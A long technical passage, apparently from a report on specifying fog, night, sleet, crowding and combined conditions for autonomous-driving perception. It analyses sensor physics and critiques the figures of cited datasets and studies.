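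Weather reports can also be too coarse. The code that WMO describes for routine reports gives visibility between 100 metres and 5 kilometres in steps of 100 metres. An increase from 100 to 200 metres more than doubles the contrast that remains at a distance of 50 metres. It is better to ask the weather service for the original sensor readings.

Records based on human observers are also ambiguous, because the 5% limit is a convention for the lowest contrast at which an observer can recognise a black object against the horizon. Koschmieder, who published the relation between contrast and distance in 1924, proposed 2%. With that limit, the rule becomes 3.9/β, and fog with a visibility of 100 metres under the current definition has a visibility of 131 metres. Specifying β as well as visibility avoids the ambiguity.

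The rule is reliable for fog droplets, but WMO advises more care when rain, snow or blowing sand reduces visibility. The equation for I also assumes that A is the same throughout the scene, which is generally true only by day, because at night a car's headlights brighten the fog nearest the car. Nor does the equation apply to lamps. The light reaching the camera from a lamp at distance d is proportional to exp(−βd)/d², so a strong lamp can remain visible at a distance where fog hides an unlit pedestrian.

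### What darkness does to a pixel

The number of photons that a pixel detects during an exposure varies at random, even when the scene is still. The count follows a Poisson distribution, so if its mean is N, its variance is also N and its standard deviation is √N. The signal-to-noise ratio, the mean divided by the standard deviation, is therefore √N, and the skewness is 1/√N.

The camera's electronics add read noise, a random error in measuring each pixel that is present even in complete darkness. If its standard deviation is r, the total variance is N + r². The table uses r = 3 detected photons as an example.

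| Average photons | Noise included | Standard deviation | Signal-to-noise ratio | Skew |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Photon noise only | 31.6 | 31.6 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | Photon and read noise | 31.8 | 31.5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | Photon noise only | 3.2 | 3.2 | 0.32 |
| 10 | Photon and read noise | 4.4 | 2.3 | 0.12 |

Read noise makes almost no difference at 1,000 photons, but at 10 photons it lowers the signal-to-noise ratio by more than a quarter. It also makes the distribution more symmetrical, because read noise is roughly symmetrical.

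Suppose a pedestrian's coat is 10% brighter than the wall behind it. If the wall sends 1,000 photons to each pixel, the difference of 100 photons is about three times the noise. If the wall sends only 10, the difference is one photon and the noise is three or four times larger. Software can still detect the coat by averaging over many pixels, but only if the pedestrian is close enough to cover that many.

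Cameras usually amplify the signal in dim light, so average brightness alone does not reveal the change. Amplifying the signal 100 times gives the 10-photon pixel the same mean as the 1,000-photon pixel, but with about 14 times as much noise. A longer exposure collects more photons but blurs moving objects. A specification for night driving should therefore record exposure time and amplification along with the light on the road. If only processed video is available, the signal-to-noise ratio on a uniform surface, such as an unmarked stretch of road, is a useful substitute.

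The clock is a poor way to define night. Paek, Kong and Wijaya (2022), in *K-Radar*, a driving dataset from South Korea with camera, lidar and radar recordings, define day as roughly 6:00 to 16:00 and night as roughly 20:00 to 4:00. In December the sun rises there after 7:00, so a dark winter morning could count as day, while most of the evening rush hour falls into neither category. The sun's angle below the horizon is easy to calculate for any recording. With a note of whether the street has lighting, it gives a workable scale for darkness when nobody has measured the light directly. (Night also changes who is on the road, which requires separate entries.)

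### Luminance and contrast across whole scenes

In *Why Divisive Normalization works in image segmentation?*, Hernández-Cámara, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2024) compared the luminance, or brightness, of seven sets of driving scenes. The sets included clear daytime Cityscapes images, versions of the same images with three densities of fog, and 50 real night images from Swiss cities. Fog raised the mean luminance and lowered the contrast. The night scenes were darker than the daytime ones but had substantially higher contrast.

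The fog result gives little independent information about real fog, because the images came from Foggy Cityscapes, which simulates fog with the equation for I. The description of the fog also has an apparent misprint. It gives β as 0.005, 0.1 and 0.2 for visibilities of 600, 300 and 150 metres, but the last two values should be 0.01 and 0.02, as in the dataset's paper. Dividing 3 by β to get the visibility in metres catches errors of this kind, since a β of 0.1 would mean a visibility of 30 metres rather than 300.

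The night images are real, but the result is easy to misread because an image can have high contrast even when little in it is visible. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues define contrast as √2 × σ/μ, where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of luminance across an image. Streetlights and illuminated signs raise σ, while the darkness around them lowers μ. In an extreme case, lamps with a luminance of 1 fill 2% of the image and everything else has a luminance of 0.05. The mean is then 0.069 and the standard deviation 0.133, which gives a contrast of 2.7. Yet only the lamps are visible, and a pedestrian standing between them would not show up.

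This example has a skew of 6.9 because a few pixels are far brighter than the rest. This kind of change in distribution type is probably the most useful whole-image description of a lit street at night. For safety, the specification should also state the contrast between pedestrians and whatever is directly behind them, separately for lit and unlit stretches of road.

### What counts as sleet, and who records it

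The UK Met Office's *Sleet* states that sleet has no internationally agreed definition and that weather observers report it as a mixture of rain and snow. According to National Geographic, meteorologists in the United States use the same word for small ice pellets, which form when falling snow melts and refreezes. The pellets typically bounce off the ground, whereas a wet mixture is more likely to stick to a lens. A developer who combines British and American records under "sleet" could therefore be mixing two different hazards. A specification should use "mixed rain and snow" or "ice pellets" instead.

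Hardly any driving datasets label sleet. Paek and colleagues label it separately in K-Radar and define it as mixed rain and snow. Their comparison lists no sleet label for any of the 11 other driving datasets it covers. *SemanticSpray++* (2024) surveys datasets recorded in bad weather and mentions fog, rain, snow and spray, but not sleet. The Shifts dataset has a sleet tag, but no camera images or lidar returns to go with it.

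Weather stations are also an unreliable source for sleet. Automated stations at US airports can distinguish rain, snow and freezing rain, but only the limited number with human observers report ice pellets and mixed precipitation. *Identifying Precipitation Types and Intensity Changes*, from the American atmospheric research organisation UCAR, explains that the current precipitation-type sensor has reached the end of its life. Researchers are testing newer sensors against high-resolution video of snow, ice pellets, rain, drizzle and mixtures. Until those sensors are widely used, an American station's records may show no sleet only because nobody was there to report it.

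A developer can search such records for likely sleet by looking for precipitation at air temperatures slightly above freezing. This will also find cold rain and wet snow, because tiny differences in temperature through the atmosphere decide which one falls, according to the Met Office. The developer should therefore label the results "possible sleet" in the specification and use video from the fleet to estimate how many were actually sleet.

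### What sleet does to sensors

K-Radar allows a direct comparison between weather types. Paek and colleagues trained similar detectors on lidar and on radar and scored how well each one located cars in three dimensions. The scores are average precision:

| Weather | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 52.3 | 49.9 |
| Fog | 42.2 | 52.8 |
| Rain | 44.5 | 42.0 |
| Sleet | 22.7 | 41.5 |
| Light snow | 40.6 | 50.6 |
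| Heavy snow | 29.7 | 44.5 |

The lidar performed worse in sleet than in any other condition, including heavy snow. The sleet froze into a layer of frost on the front of the sensor, so the laser pulses could not reach some of the cars ahead. Raindrops slid off the same surface. Interpolating between the scores for rain and light snow would have predicted a lidar score of about 43 in sleet, nearly twice the actual score.

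The detectors had trained on every type of weather, including sleet, so unfamiliarity does not explain the fall in performance. Much of the fall presumably reflects information that never reached the detectors. More sleet in the training data would not restore that information, but a heated or self-cleaning sensor cover might.

Twelve of K-Radar's 58 sequences were recorded in sleet, each lasting about a minute. Their sequence numbers form three runs of consecutive numbers, so they may come from as few as three outings. Lidar's 30-point difference is probably too large to be due to chance differences between outings, but the radar's 8-point loss is less certain. When Paek and colleagues scored the radar over a wider area, it did slightly better in sleet than in normal weather, 48.1 against 45.5. The roads also differed between weather types, and the normal recordings include alleys lined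 with parked cars, which are harder than most scenes.

Frost on a camera lens has an effect similar to fog. If an even layer of frost lets through a share t of the light and adds a pale brightness of its own, the fog equation applies, but t no longer depends on distance, so a nearby pedestrian fades as much as a distant one. The similarity may explain an odd result from Agnihotri and colleagues, in which scores on artificial frost predicted scores in real fog better than scores on artificial fog did. Their frost filter blends a semi-transparent picture of frost into the image, which lowers contrast much as fog does.

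Real deposits are often uneven. A lump of slush can block part of the view completely and leave the rest clear, so the image's average contrast may barely change even though a pedestrian is hidden. The specification should therefore state how much of the lens is covered, which part, and how much contrast remains elsewhere. Deposits also build up. In heavy snow, five minutes of driving covered the front camera, lidar and radar surfaces of the K-Radar car, so the record should include the time since someone last cleaned the sensors as well as the weather.

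Lidar can lose real points while gaining false ones, because frost removes returns from distant cars and falling flakes create false returns close to the sensor. If 200 real points disappear and 200 false ones appear, the total stays the same. Counting points on real objects separately from points on precipitation reveals both changes.

Sleet can leave slush on the road, which reduces grip and which other vehicles throw into the air. *SemanticSpray++* shows how to label the airborne part. It separates lidar points on vehicles from points on spray, using recordings made at different speeds in a highway-like setting. Those recordings are from wet roads, however, and slush is heavier and may stick to a sensor, so their figures are at best a starting point. A slush entry should give the depth of the slush, the measured grip, and the speed and distance of the vehicle ahead. It should also give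 the frequency of slush separately from that of sleet.

### What *Lost in Fog* tested

Most results so far concern detection, but in *Lost in Fog*, Priyadershi and Frtunikj (2026) tested how degraded camera images affect a car's planned path. They used Alpamayo R1, a 10-billion-parameter model that takes camera images and the car's recent movement, plans the next 6.4 seconds of driving as 64 points, and writes a short explanation of the plan. They ran it on 1,996 recorded driving scenes, once with clean images and once under each of eight conditions.

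With clean images, the planned path was on average 2.00 metres from the path the car actually drove. The table gives the increase in that error, the share of scenes in which the explanation changed, and the share in which the planned path moved by more than 5 metres on the paper's measure of deviation.

| Condition | Change to the image | Added error | Explanation changed | Deviation above 5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
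| Noise | Standard deviation 10 | 0.01 m | 18.1% | 18.8% |
| Noise | Standard deviation 30 | 0.07 m | 35.0% | 48.5% |
| Noise | Standard deviation 50 | 0.15 m | 45.4% | 61.0% |
| Noise | Standard deviation 70 | 0.30 m | 52.7% | 70.6% |
| Dark | Brightness × 0.4 | 0.05 m | 39.0% | 51.7% |
| Bright | Brightness × 1.6 | 0.06 m | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Light fog | α = 0.3 | 0.06 m | 16.9% | 18.1% |
| Heavy fog | α = 0.7 | 0.09 m | 33.8% | 47.3% |

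The main finding is that the model's path deviated by a mean of 21.8 metres when its explanation changed and 4.1 metres when the explanation stayed the same. In one typical failure, the model went from keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead to writing that nothing needed attention. Its stated confidence was the same with degraded images as with clean ones.

Each of those distances combines the gaps between the clean and degraded paths at all 64 points, by adding their squares and taking the square root. The deviation can't be an average gap, because the clean and degraded paths were each about 2 metres from the true path on average, and so at most about 4 metres from each other, while the mean deviation over all conditions was about 10 metres. A deviation of 5 metres corresponds to a typical gap of 0.6 metres per point, or 1.1 metres at the end of the path if the gap grows steadily.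 Priyadershi and Frtunikj describe a deviation above 5 metres as enough for a multi-lane departure at highway speed, which does not follow from their formula. The 21.8-metre figure is more worrying, since with the same steady growth the paths end 4.7 metres apart, more than the width of a lane.

Some of the explanations may also have changed for reasons mostly unrelated to perception. The model's words are sampled partly at random, and even with the random seed fixed, as it was in this test, a tiny change in the image can change one word and alter everything after it. The mildest noise added almost no error but still changed 18% of the explanations. A run with imperceptible noise would have shown how many changes to expect from this sampling effect alone.

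### What the fog parameter measures

*Lost in Fog* equates an α of 0.3 with a visibility of about 500 metres and an α of 0.7 with about 100 metres. It calls α a scattering coefficient but gives no unit for it, and it gives no source for the distances that the fog equation requires.

If α were β in units of one per metre, the 3/β rule would give visibilities of 10 metres at 0.3 and about 4 metres at 0.7. Changing the unit would not explain the stated visibilities, which differ by a factor of 5, because raising β from 0.3 to 0.7 divides visibility by 2.3 in any unit.

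Another possibility is that α is the share of fog colour blended into the image, or 1 − t. The transmissions would then be 0.7 and 0.3. For an object 50 metres away, these correspond to visibilities of 420 and 125 metres, which is fairly close to the stated values. But a single blending share for the whole image would fade a car 5 metres away as much as one 200 metres away. That resembles frost on the lens more than fog. The paper does not settle which version its authors used, so its heavy-fog result should not go into a specification as the effect of 100-metre visibility. (The fog settings in the SHIFT simulator have the same weakness, since they are not visibilities either.)

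The "dark" condition is also a poor substitute for night. Multiplying every pixel by 0.4 reduces the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so contrast, as Hernández-Cámara and colleagues define it, does not change, whereas their real night images had higher contrast than the daytime ones. Nor does it add noise or streetlights.

The noise conditions add the same amount of noise to bright and dark pixels, whereas photon noise grows with the signal. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a mid-grey pixel has a signal-to-noise ratio of 13 at the mildest setting and 1.8 at the strongest. Photon noise alone would produce those ratios at about 160 and 3 photons. The strongest setting therefore combines the noise of an extremely dark scene with the brightness of an ordinary one. The noise also changes independently from frame to frame, whereas a dirty lens would degrade every frame in the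 same place.

The study is still useful for choosing performance measures. The average error grew by only 15% under the strongest noise, although most of the paths had moved, because a path can move without ending up further from the true one. A specification that reported only one average for all driving would not show where the error grew most, which was in scenes with stop signals (by up to 0.36 metres) and scenes where the car was following another vehicle (by up to 0.34 metres).

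### Filtered images and real winter recordings

Diet, Kassem Sbeyti and Karg (2024), in *Prediction Accuracy & Reliability*, tested models on both filtered and recorded weather. They cut images of single objects out of BDD100K, trained one network to name the object and another to draw a box around it, and then applied rain and fog filters at two strengths. For real weather they used winter recordings from the Waterloo region of Canada, which Pitropov, Garcia and colleagues (2020), in *Canadian Adverse Driving Conditions Dataset*, had collected with eight cameras and a lidar. These are the results for the network design that held up best:

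| Test images | Correct class | Overlap with the true box |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BDD100K images | 94.8% | 0.858 |
| Real Canadian winter | 92.8% | 0.815 |
| Light fog filter | 91.2% | 0.836 |
| Light rain filter | 85.0% | 0.823 |
| Heavy fog filter | 83.0% | 0.784 |
| Heavy rain filter | 72.9% | 0.769 |

The middle column can't show that filters exaggerate bad weather, because Diet and colleagues used no snow filter and so compared artificial rain and fog with real weather that was mostly snowfall. The Canadian images also contain only pedestrians and vehicles, while the filtered images contain seven classes, which gives the model more ways to be wrong. The model had also trained on 1,950 images taken in snow but only 36 taken in fog.

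The box results are fairer because the number of classes doesn't affect them. On this measure, the real winter images were harder than either light filter, although they had been easier to classify. Whether a filter looks too harsh or too mild therefore depends on the task. Even this comparison mixes the effect of weather with differences in cameras, streets and labelling, since Diet and colleagues had to redraw the boxes on the Canadian images by hand.

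A developer could test a snow filter more cleanly by recording the same street in clear weather and in snow, then applying the filter to the clear images at a strength matched to the measured snowfall. If the filtered images and the real snow images produced similar scores for each class and distance, the developer could use the filter for streets that nobody had recorded in snow.

Simulated weather has a better record as training data. Sakaridis and colleagues retrained a segmentation model on 498 images with simulated fog and tested it on 101 photographs of real fog. Its score rose from 34.9 to 37.8 out of 100. When the fog was simulated using a cruder method of filling in missing distances, the score reached only 36.2, so the physical accuracy of the simulation seems to matter. In simulated tests, each retrained model performed well in fog up to the density it was trained on and worse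 in denser fog. This is a good reason to state the maximum fog density in the training data as well as the average.

Fully simulated scenes may also have the wrong brightness even before anyone adds weather. Hernández-Cámara and colleagues generated scenes in the CARLA simulator at all times of day, and the most common luminance in that set was lower than in the real night images. A developer should compare the simulator's clear daytime scenes with real ones before attributing any difference to the simulated fog or darkness.

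### One weather, three sensors

Fog reduces the contrast of camera images, but it can remove lidar returns entirely. A lidar pulse crosses the fog twice, so the fraction that survives is exp(−2βd), where β is the fog's extinction coefficient and d is the distance to the target. At 50 metres in 100-metre visibility, that is 5%, before the usual weakening with distance. This calculation assumes that fog weakens infrared light about as much as visible light, and measurements by Weihmayr and colleagues in artificial fog suggest that such formulas can greatly overstate the loss. Because a lidar registers a return only if it exceeds the detection threshold, the natural statistic is the probability of a return, or the number of points on a pedestrian at a stated distance.

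Radar waves are about 4 millimetres long, thousands of times longer than lidar waves, and pass through droplets and snowflakes much more easily. In the K-Radar results, fog lowered the lidar detector's score by 10 points but did not lower the radar detector's. The specification still needs radar entries for heavy rain and for water or ice on the sensor's cover.

Darkness itself needs almost no entry for lidar or radar, because both emit their own signals. For a camera-only system like the one in the Tesla crashes, the camera column in the table below has to cover every hazard.

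| Condition | Measured outdoors | Camera | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | Distribution of visibility; β | Contrast of pedestrians at stated distances; brightness of the fog | Points on a pedestrian at stated distances; false points from fog | Detection rate compared with clear air |
| Night | Light on the road, or sun angle and street lighting | Signal-to-noise ratio; exposure and amplification; local contrast | None for darkness itself | None for darkness itself |
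| Sleet | Precipitation rate; air temperature; rain and snow, or ice pellets | Share of lens covered; contrast through the rest | Share of directions blocked; false points from flakes | Signal lost through a wet or icy cover |
| Slush on the road | Depth; grip; speed of the vehicle ahead | Share of view hidden by spray; deposits on the lens | False points behind vehicles; deposits on the cover | Deposits on the cover |

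All the sensors should share one set of outdoor measurements, with the same units and time stamps, so that the developer can count the minutes in which the camera and the lidar both fall below their limits. This count is especially important for sleet, which can freeze over both sensors within the same few minutes.

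## Specifying crowded scenes and combinations of conditions

Crowding changes the scene itself, while fog, darkness and sleet degrade a sensor's view of it. People in a crowd are harder to detect because they hide one another, and their movements are harder to predict because they react to one another. Describing both problems requires more than one measure of crowding.

### Four measures of crowding

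The number of people per frame is the easiest measure to obtain. *CrowdHuman* (2018) introduced a dataset of crowd photographs with an average of about 22.6 people per image. The average is about 7 in CityPersons, which adds pedestrian labels to the street scenes of Cityscapes, and about 1 in KITTI. A wider lens takes in more people, so the number depends on the camera as well as the street. It is also a poor guide to how hard people are to detect. The detector in *DensePed-Lite* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found 71% of the people in CrowdHuman but only 53% of those in CityPersons, and every other detector the paper compared on both datasets also found a larger share in CrowdHuman. CrowdHuman's larger training set, about 15,000 images against 2,975, may explain part of the gap.

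The number of people per square metre depends on the area chosen, though not on the lens. Twenty people at a bus stop have a density of 2 per square metre over the 10 square metres where they stand, but 0.2 if the area is widened to 100 square metres. The measure also does not account for viewpoint. People who are clearly separate from above may overlap almost completely in the view of a camera at windscreen height.

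The share of each person that is hidden is more closely related to detection. *CityPersons* (2017) reports that fewer than 30% of its pedestrians are fully visible, against more than 60% in the older Caltech dataset. Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, list results for ten detectors published between 2018 and 2022. The best had a miss rate of 8.7% for CityPersons pedestrians who were at least 65% visible and 32.6% for those who were less visible. (These rates are averages over several settings of the detector, from cautious to permissive.)

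Feifel and colleagues also separate people hidden by other people from people hidden by objects. A specification should do the same, because a festival increases the first kind and a row of parked vans increases the second. Khoshkdahan, Akbari and colleagues (2025) found in *Beyond Overall Accuracy* that hiding the lower body reduces detection more than hiding the upper body or head, so a person 40% hidden by a parked car may be harder to detect than one 40% hidden by an umbrella.

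Someone who is completely hidden has no visible share to measure, so the specification needs a separate entry for how often, and for how long, people near the road disappear from view. *BeyondSight* (Papais, 2026) gives an example in which a driving model stops accounting for a road user who disappears behind another vehicle, then plans a path across that road user's actual route.

Spacing, the distance from each person to the nearest other person, is most useful for predicting movement, but it does not show who is with whom. *Social groups in pedestrian crowds* (Nicolas and Hassan, 2021) reports that two companions typically walk about 80 centimetres apart. Two strangers at that distance may be about to step around each other, while two friends will probably stay side by side.

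It is better to record each person's position on the ground and what fraction of each person is visible than to choose one measure at the start, because an analyst can then calculate all four measures.

### How crowding affects detection and prediction

*Occlusion for Free* (Onyenweaku, Adele and colleagues, 2026) reports that a detector missed 27% of the largely hidden pedestrians in KITTI and 3% of the fully visible ones. The hidden pedestrians were also farther away on average (16.9 metres against 13.2), so distance may explain some of the difference. A specification should therefore state the share of pedestrians who are largely hidden separately for each range of distances.

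The paper also describes a way to find partly hidden people in unlabelled video. The height of the box around a pedestrian gives one estimate of distance, and a depth model gives another. If something stands in front of the person, the nearest surface in the box is closer than the height implies. The method multiplies the smallest depth in the box by the box's height, and a low result suggests the person is partly hidden. On KITTI, this score distinguished largely hidden from fully visible pedestrians with an AUC of 0.909, and it worked about as well within fixed distance ranges. A fleet operator could use it to compare streets, although it gives a ranking rather than a percentage and leaves out everyone the detector missed.

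Crowding may also partly explain why detectors do badly in new cities. A detector trained on KITTI scored 88.1 on that dataset but only 44.8 on 350 street images from Lagos. One trained on CityPersons, which has seven times as many people per image, scored 73.6 on the same Lagos images. But the two training sets also differ in size, geography, camera and labelling, so Onyenweaku and colleagues conclude only that the CityPersons detector transfers better.

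The effect of crowding on prediction depends on how performance is measured. *Social LSTM with Dynamic Occupancy Modeling for Realistic Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction* (Alia, Chraibi and Seyfried, 2025) used the paths of people at Lyon's Festival of Lights, at densities from 0.2 to 2.2 people per square metre. A standard model predicted four seconds of movement from the previous three. The table gives its average position error and the share of predicted paths that came within 40 centimetres of another predicted path, which counts as a collision.

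| Density | Average error | Paths with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.40 m | 41.6% |
| Medium | 0.28 m | 29.0% |
| High | 0.22 m | 36.9% |
| Very high | 0.21 m | 57.4% |

The position error nearly halves from the lowest density to the highest, presumably because people in a dense crowd walk slowly and don't get far in four seconds. A specification that limited only this error would treat the densest crowd as the easiest case. The collision rate makes the densest crowd look like the hardest case, but it overstates the problem because people in the densest scenes actually stood less than 40 centimetres apart.

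Better predictions don't necessarily make a vehicle move better. *Model Predictive Control for Crowd Navigation via Learning-Based Trajectory Prediction* (Aslam, Derajic et al., 2025) tested a learned predictor on a real robot. The predictor reduced prediction errors by up to 76% in sparse settings, compared with assuming that people keep a constant velocity. The robot's performance while moving did not match its prediction scores, because the learned predictions were broader and more cautious. A specification for crowds should therefore include a measure of the vehicle's movement, such as how often it stops unnecessarily.

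### The same average with different crowds

Suppose a camera records an average of 8 people per frame. If people appeared independently and at a constant rate, the count would follow a Poisson distribution, and about 1 in 4,000 frames would contain 20 or more people.

Real counts usually vary more than this. Golchin, Rekabdar and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Pedestrian Volumes from GIS-Derived Built-Environment Features*, describe the negative binomial distribution as the standard choice for pedestrian counts. It has a mean μ and a dispersion parameter θ, and its variance is

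μ + μ²/θ

A smaller θ therefore means more variation. (Some software reports 1/θ instead, so a specification should include the formula.) With μ = 8 and θ = 2, the variance is 8 + 64/2 = 40, and the probability of exactly n people is

P(N = n) = (n + 1) × 0.2² × 0.8ⁿ

Adding up the probabilities from 20 upwards gives 5 × 0.8²⁰, or 5.8%.

| | Poisson | Negative binomial, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 8 | 8 |
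| Standard deviation | 2.8 | 6.3 |
| Frames with nobody | 0.03% | 4% |
| Frames with 20 or more people | 0.025% | 5.8% |

The second street has about 230 times as many very crowded frames as the first, and far more empty ones. A developer who knew only the mean could decide that crowds of 20 were too rare to test.

*Modeling bike counts in a bike-sharing system* (2020) explains the negative binomial as a mixture of Poisson distributions. The count at any one place and time is Poisson, but its mean varies according to a gamma distribution. This suits a car that drives through both quiet and busy streets. The paper also mistakenly recommends the negative binomial for counts that vary less than a Poisson distribution. It cannot fit them, because the variance it adds to the Poisson's, μ²/θ, cannot be negative. Such counts could occur on a narrow, packed pavement, where space limits how many people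 fit.

City authorities often count how many people pass a junction rather than how many are there at one moment. Multiplying the arrival rate by the average time each person stays gives the average number present. If 960 people pass in two hours and each spends a minute at the junction, an average of 8 are there at any moment. This gives only the mean, so θ still has to come from repeated counts.

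### Why groups matter

The Poisson model also fails because many people arrive together. In *The walking behaviour of pedestrian social groups*, Moussaïd, Perozo and colleagues (2010) filmed pedestrians in Toulouse. They found that 55% were walking in groups on a working day, at 0.03 people per square metre, and 70% on a Saturday in a shopping street, at 0.25 people per square metre.

Grouping people into pairs is enough to make crowded frames much more common. If everyone walked in pairs, an average of 8 people per frame would mean an average of 4 pairs, and a frame with at least 20 people would need at least 10 pairs. If pairs arrived independently, this would happen in 0.8% of frames, about 32 times as often as when people arrive one by one.

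If groups arrive independently and stay together, the variance of the count divided by its mean equals the average size of the group that a randomly chosen person belongs to. Estimated from the group sizes collected by Nicolas and Hassan, this ratio is about 1.2 in an underground passage in Osaka, where 82% of people walked alone, 2.0 in the Toulouse shopping street, and 2.8 at German fairs, where only 3% walked alone. The ratio in the negative binomial example is 5, so groups of these sizes could not produce it on their own. The rest would have to come from changes in the average count between streets, hours and days.

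Groups also affect who is visible. Companions tend to walk side by side, so when a pair crosses the road in front of a car, the person nearer the camera hides the other. The same pair walking along the pavement towards the car would be fully visible. An average density leaves out both the size of the groups and the direction they walk.

The SHIFT simulator dataset has three density levels for pedestrians (100, 200 or 400 on the whole map) and three for vehicles (50, 100 or 250). Four hundred pedestrians could be spread across town or gathered at one crossing, so "crowded" does not indicate how many the camera sees. The dataset also records the number of objects in each frame, and a specification should use the distribution of these counts instead of the density labels.

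### Crowds at particular times

Crowding depends on other conditions that the specification already lists. *Estimating Mixed-Mode Urban Trail Traffic Using Negative Binomial Regression Models* (2022) found that weather and day of the week had significant, consistent effects on the numbers of walkers and cyclists at six sites in Minneapolis. Such a model gives each combination of conditions its own mean. Suppose the mean of 8 applies to a dry weekday, doubles on a Saturday and halves in rain, while θ stays at 2. Then 20 or more people would appear in 5.8% of frames on a dry weekday, 31% on a dry Saturday and 0.2% on a rainy weekday, so a team that recorded only on rainy weekdays would collect very few crowded frames.

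Many datasets have the opposite bias, toward crowded scenes. *A Lightweight Crowd Model for Robot Social Navigation* (2025) used only Sunday recordings because they were consistently denser. Marpally, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected *ACME*, a robot navigation dataset from five countries, at places and times chosen to maximize encounters. Such data are useful for studying how people move in a crowd, including local habits such as keeping left in Japan and right in Germany, but not for estimating how often a vehicle will meet a crowd.

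A specification needs the joint frequency of crowds and darkness as well as the frequency of each. Suppose a taxi fleet operates for 3,000 hours a year, of which 2% are crowded and 10% are after 10 p.m. If crowding were independent of the hour, the fleet would spend 6 hours a year in late-night crowds. But if half the crowded hours fall after 10 p.m. because concerts and football matches end late, the figure is 30 hours. Event calendars and the fleet's records of pedestrian counts by hour and weather can supply the joint frequency. SHIFT can't supply it, because its makers drew pedestrian density, like time of day, separately from the weather.

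### A driving study with five factors

Mallak and Maalouf (2026), in *Robustness Is a Function, Not a Number*, measured how well driving models cope when several conditions change together. They describe each environment by five factors:

- scene: rural or urban
- season: spring, summer, autumn or winter
- weather: dry, rain or snow
- time: day or night
- other agents: cars or animals

This gives 2 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 96 environments. Each environment differs from 8 others in one factor, from 24 in two, from 34 in three, and from the remaining 29 in four or five. Some are only theoretical, such as the eight that combine summer with snow.

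The models drove in VISTA, a simulator that turns recorded drives into scenes in which a model's steering determines its next input. Each test lasted 200 steps at 30 frames per second, or 6.7 seconds, and a model succeeded if the test did not end early. Each environment had 100 tests.

Averaged over models, success fell by about 31% both from rural to urban scenes and from day to night, by about 10% when animals replaced cars, and by about 7% from dry weather to moderate rain. Crowding probably explains some of the drop in urban scenes, but the study cannot isolate its effect because none of the five factors is the number of people or vehicles.

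The choice of model mattered more than most of the conditions. The models in the main comparison were trained on 14 recorded drives through a rural area on dry summer days, with cars on the road. The table gives their average success in changed environments and their time per decision.

| Model | Average success | Time per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 40.4% | About 7 ms |
| Small vision transformer | 57.2% | 17 ms |
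| Same, with DINO features | 84.0% | About 40 ms |
| Same, with CLIP features | 86.4% | About 67 ms |
| Same, with BLIP-2 features | 88.5% | 2,355 ms |

DINO, CLIP and BLIP-2 are large image models that other researchers had trained on general image collections. Mallak and Maalouf left them unchanged and trained only a small driving model on their output. At 30 frames per second, a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds, and DINO is slightly too slow to process every frame. With BLIP-2, a car at 30 mph travels about 32 metres before the decision is ready. The simplest temporal approach, giving a vision transformer 16 successive frames, averaged 49.2%, less than the vision transformer that received a single frame.

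### Effects that do not add

The single-factor drops would be enough to predict every combination if they simply added up. They do not. Here are some results for the model with BLIP-2 features, all in summer with cars:

| Environment | Success |
|---|---|
| Rural, dry, day (as in training) | 100% |
| Rural, dry, night | 92.1% |
| Urban, dry, day | 60.6% |
| Urban, dry, night | 84.8% |
| Urban, rain, day | 80.7% |

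Night alone causes a drop of 7.9 points and the urban scene alone a drop of 39.4, so adding the two drops predicts 52.7% for an urban night. The actual figure is 84.8%, better than in the city by day. Mallak and Maalouf suggest that street lighting may restore some of the visible edges. But rain also appears to make city driving easier, by 20 points, and street lighting does not explain that. Because the simulator builds its scenes from recorded drives, the dry urban day scenes may have been recorded on harder roads. Separating an interaction between conditions from a difference in roads would require recording the same streets in all four combinations of dry and wet, day and night.

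The number of changed factors is also a poor guide to difficulty. The BLIP-2 model averaged 89.0% with one change, 87.6% with two and 89.8% with three. The paper treats the rise at three changes as evidence of interactions. However, the averages come from 5 of the 8 environments with one change, 7 of the 24 with two and only 3 of the 34 with three. One of those last three environments is a rural winter day with snow and animals, where the model scored 98.7%, so a different selection could have produced a fall.

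The largest reported drops all involve a change of season. Going from autumn to spring lowered success by 85%, and going from a spring day to a summer night lowered it by 81%. But testing these shifts requires models trained in the starting season, and the study's autumn model was trained on only 1 recorded drive and its spring model on only 5. The drops may therefore be due as much to limited training data as to the changes in conditions.

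The estimate of how much more training data helps has a similar problem. The paper reports a gain of 11.8 points from increasing the number of drives from 5 to 14, but the smaller set comes from spring and the larger one from summer. When both sets come from summer, the gain is 4.8 points. Adding rural night drives to the training data raised the BLIP-2 model's success on dry urban days from 60.6% to 70.1%, but lowered it by 1.7 points in the original environment.

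Mallak and Maalouf acknowledge that they used a simulator and coarse categories. The driving models they trained are also small, and 6.7 seconds is too short for many traffic situations to develop. The percentages therefore should not go into a specification for a commercial car, but the results give good reason to test important combinations directly.

### Choosing which combinations to test

Even five coarse factors produce too many combinations to test thoroughly. After removing the impossible ones, a developer can rank the rest by multiplying three estimates: how often the combination occurs, how likely the system is to fail in it, and how much harm a failure would cause. In this invented example, the estimates of failure and harm are relative to a dry day with few people.

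| Combination | Share of hours | Failures per hour | Harm per failure | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry day, few people | 60% | 1 | 1 | 0.60 |
| Dry day, crowd | 5% | 3 | 4 | 0.60 |
| Dry night, few people | 25% | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Dry night, crowd | 1% | 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| Rainy night, crowd | 0.2% | 15 | 4 | 0.12 |

Dry nights with a crowd make up only 1% of the hours but 16% of the total risk in the table. Rainy nights with a crowd rank last, but their failure rate is a guess. If the true rate were 100 instead of 15, their product would be 0.80, the highest in the table. A few early tests on rainy nights with a crowd would be more useful than many extra tests on dry days, because they could change the ranking.

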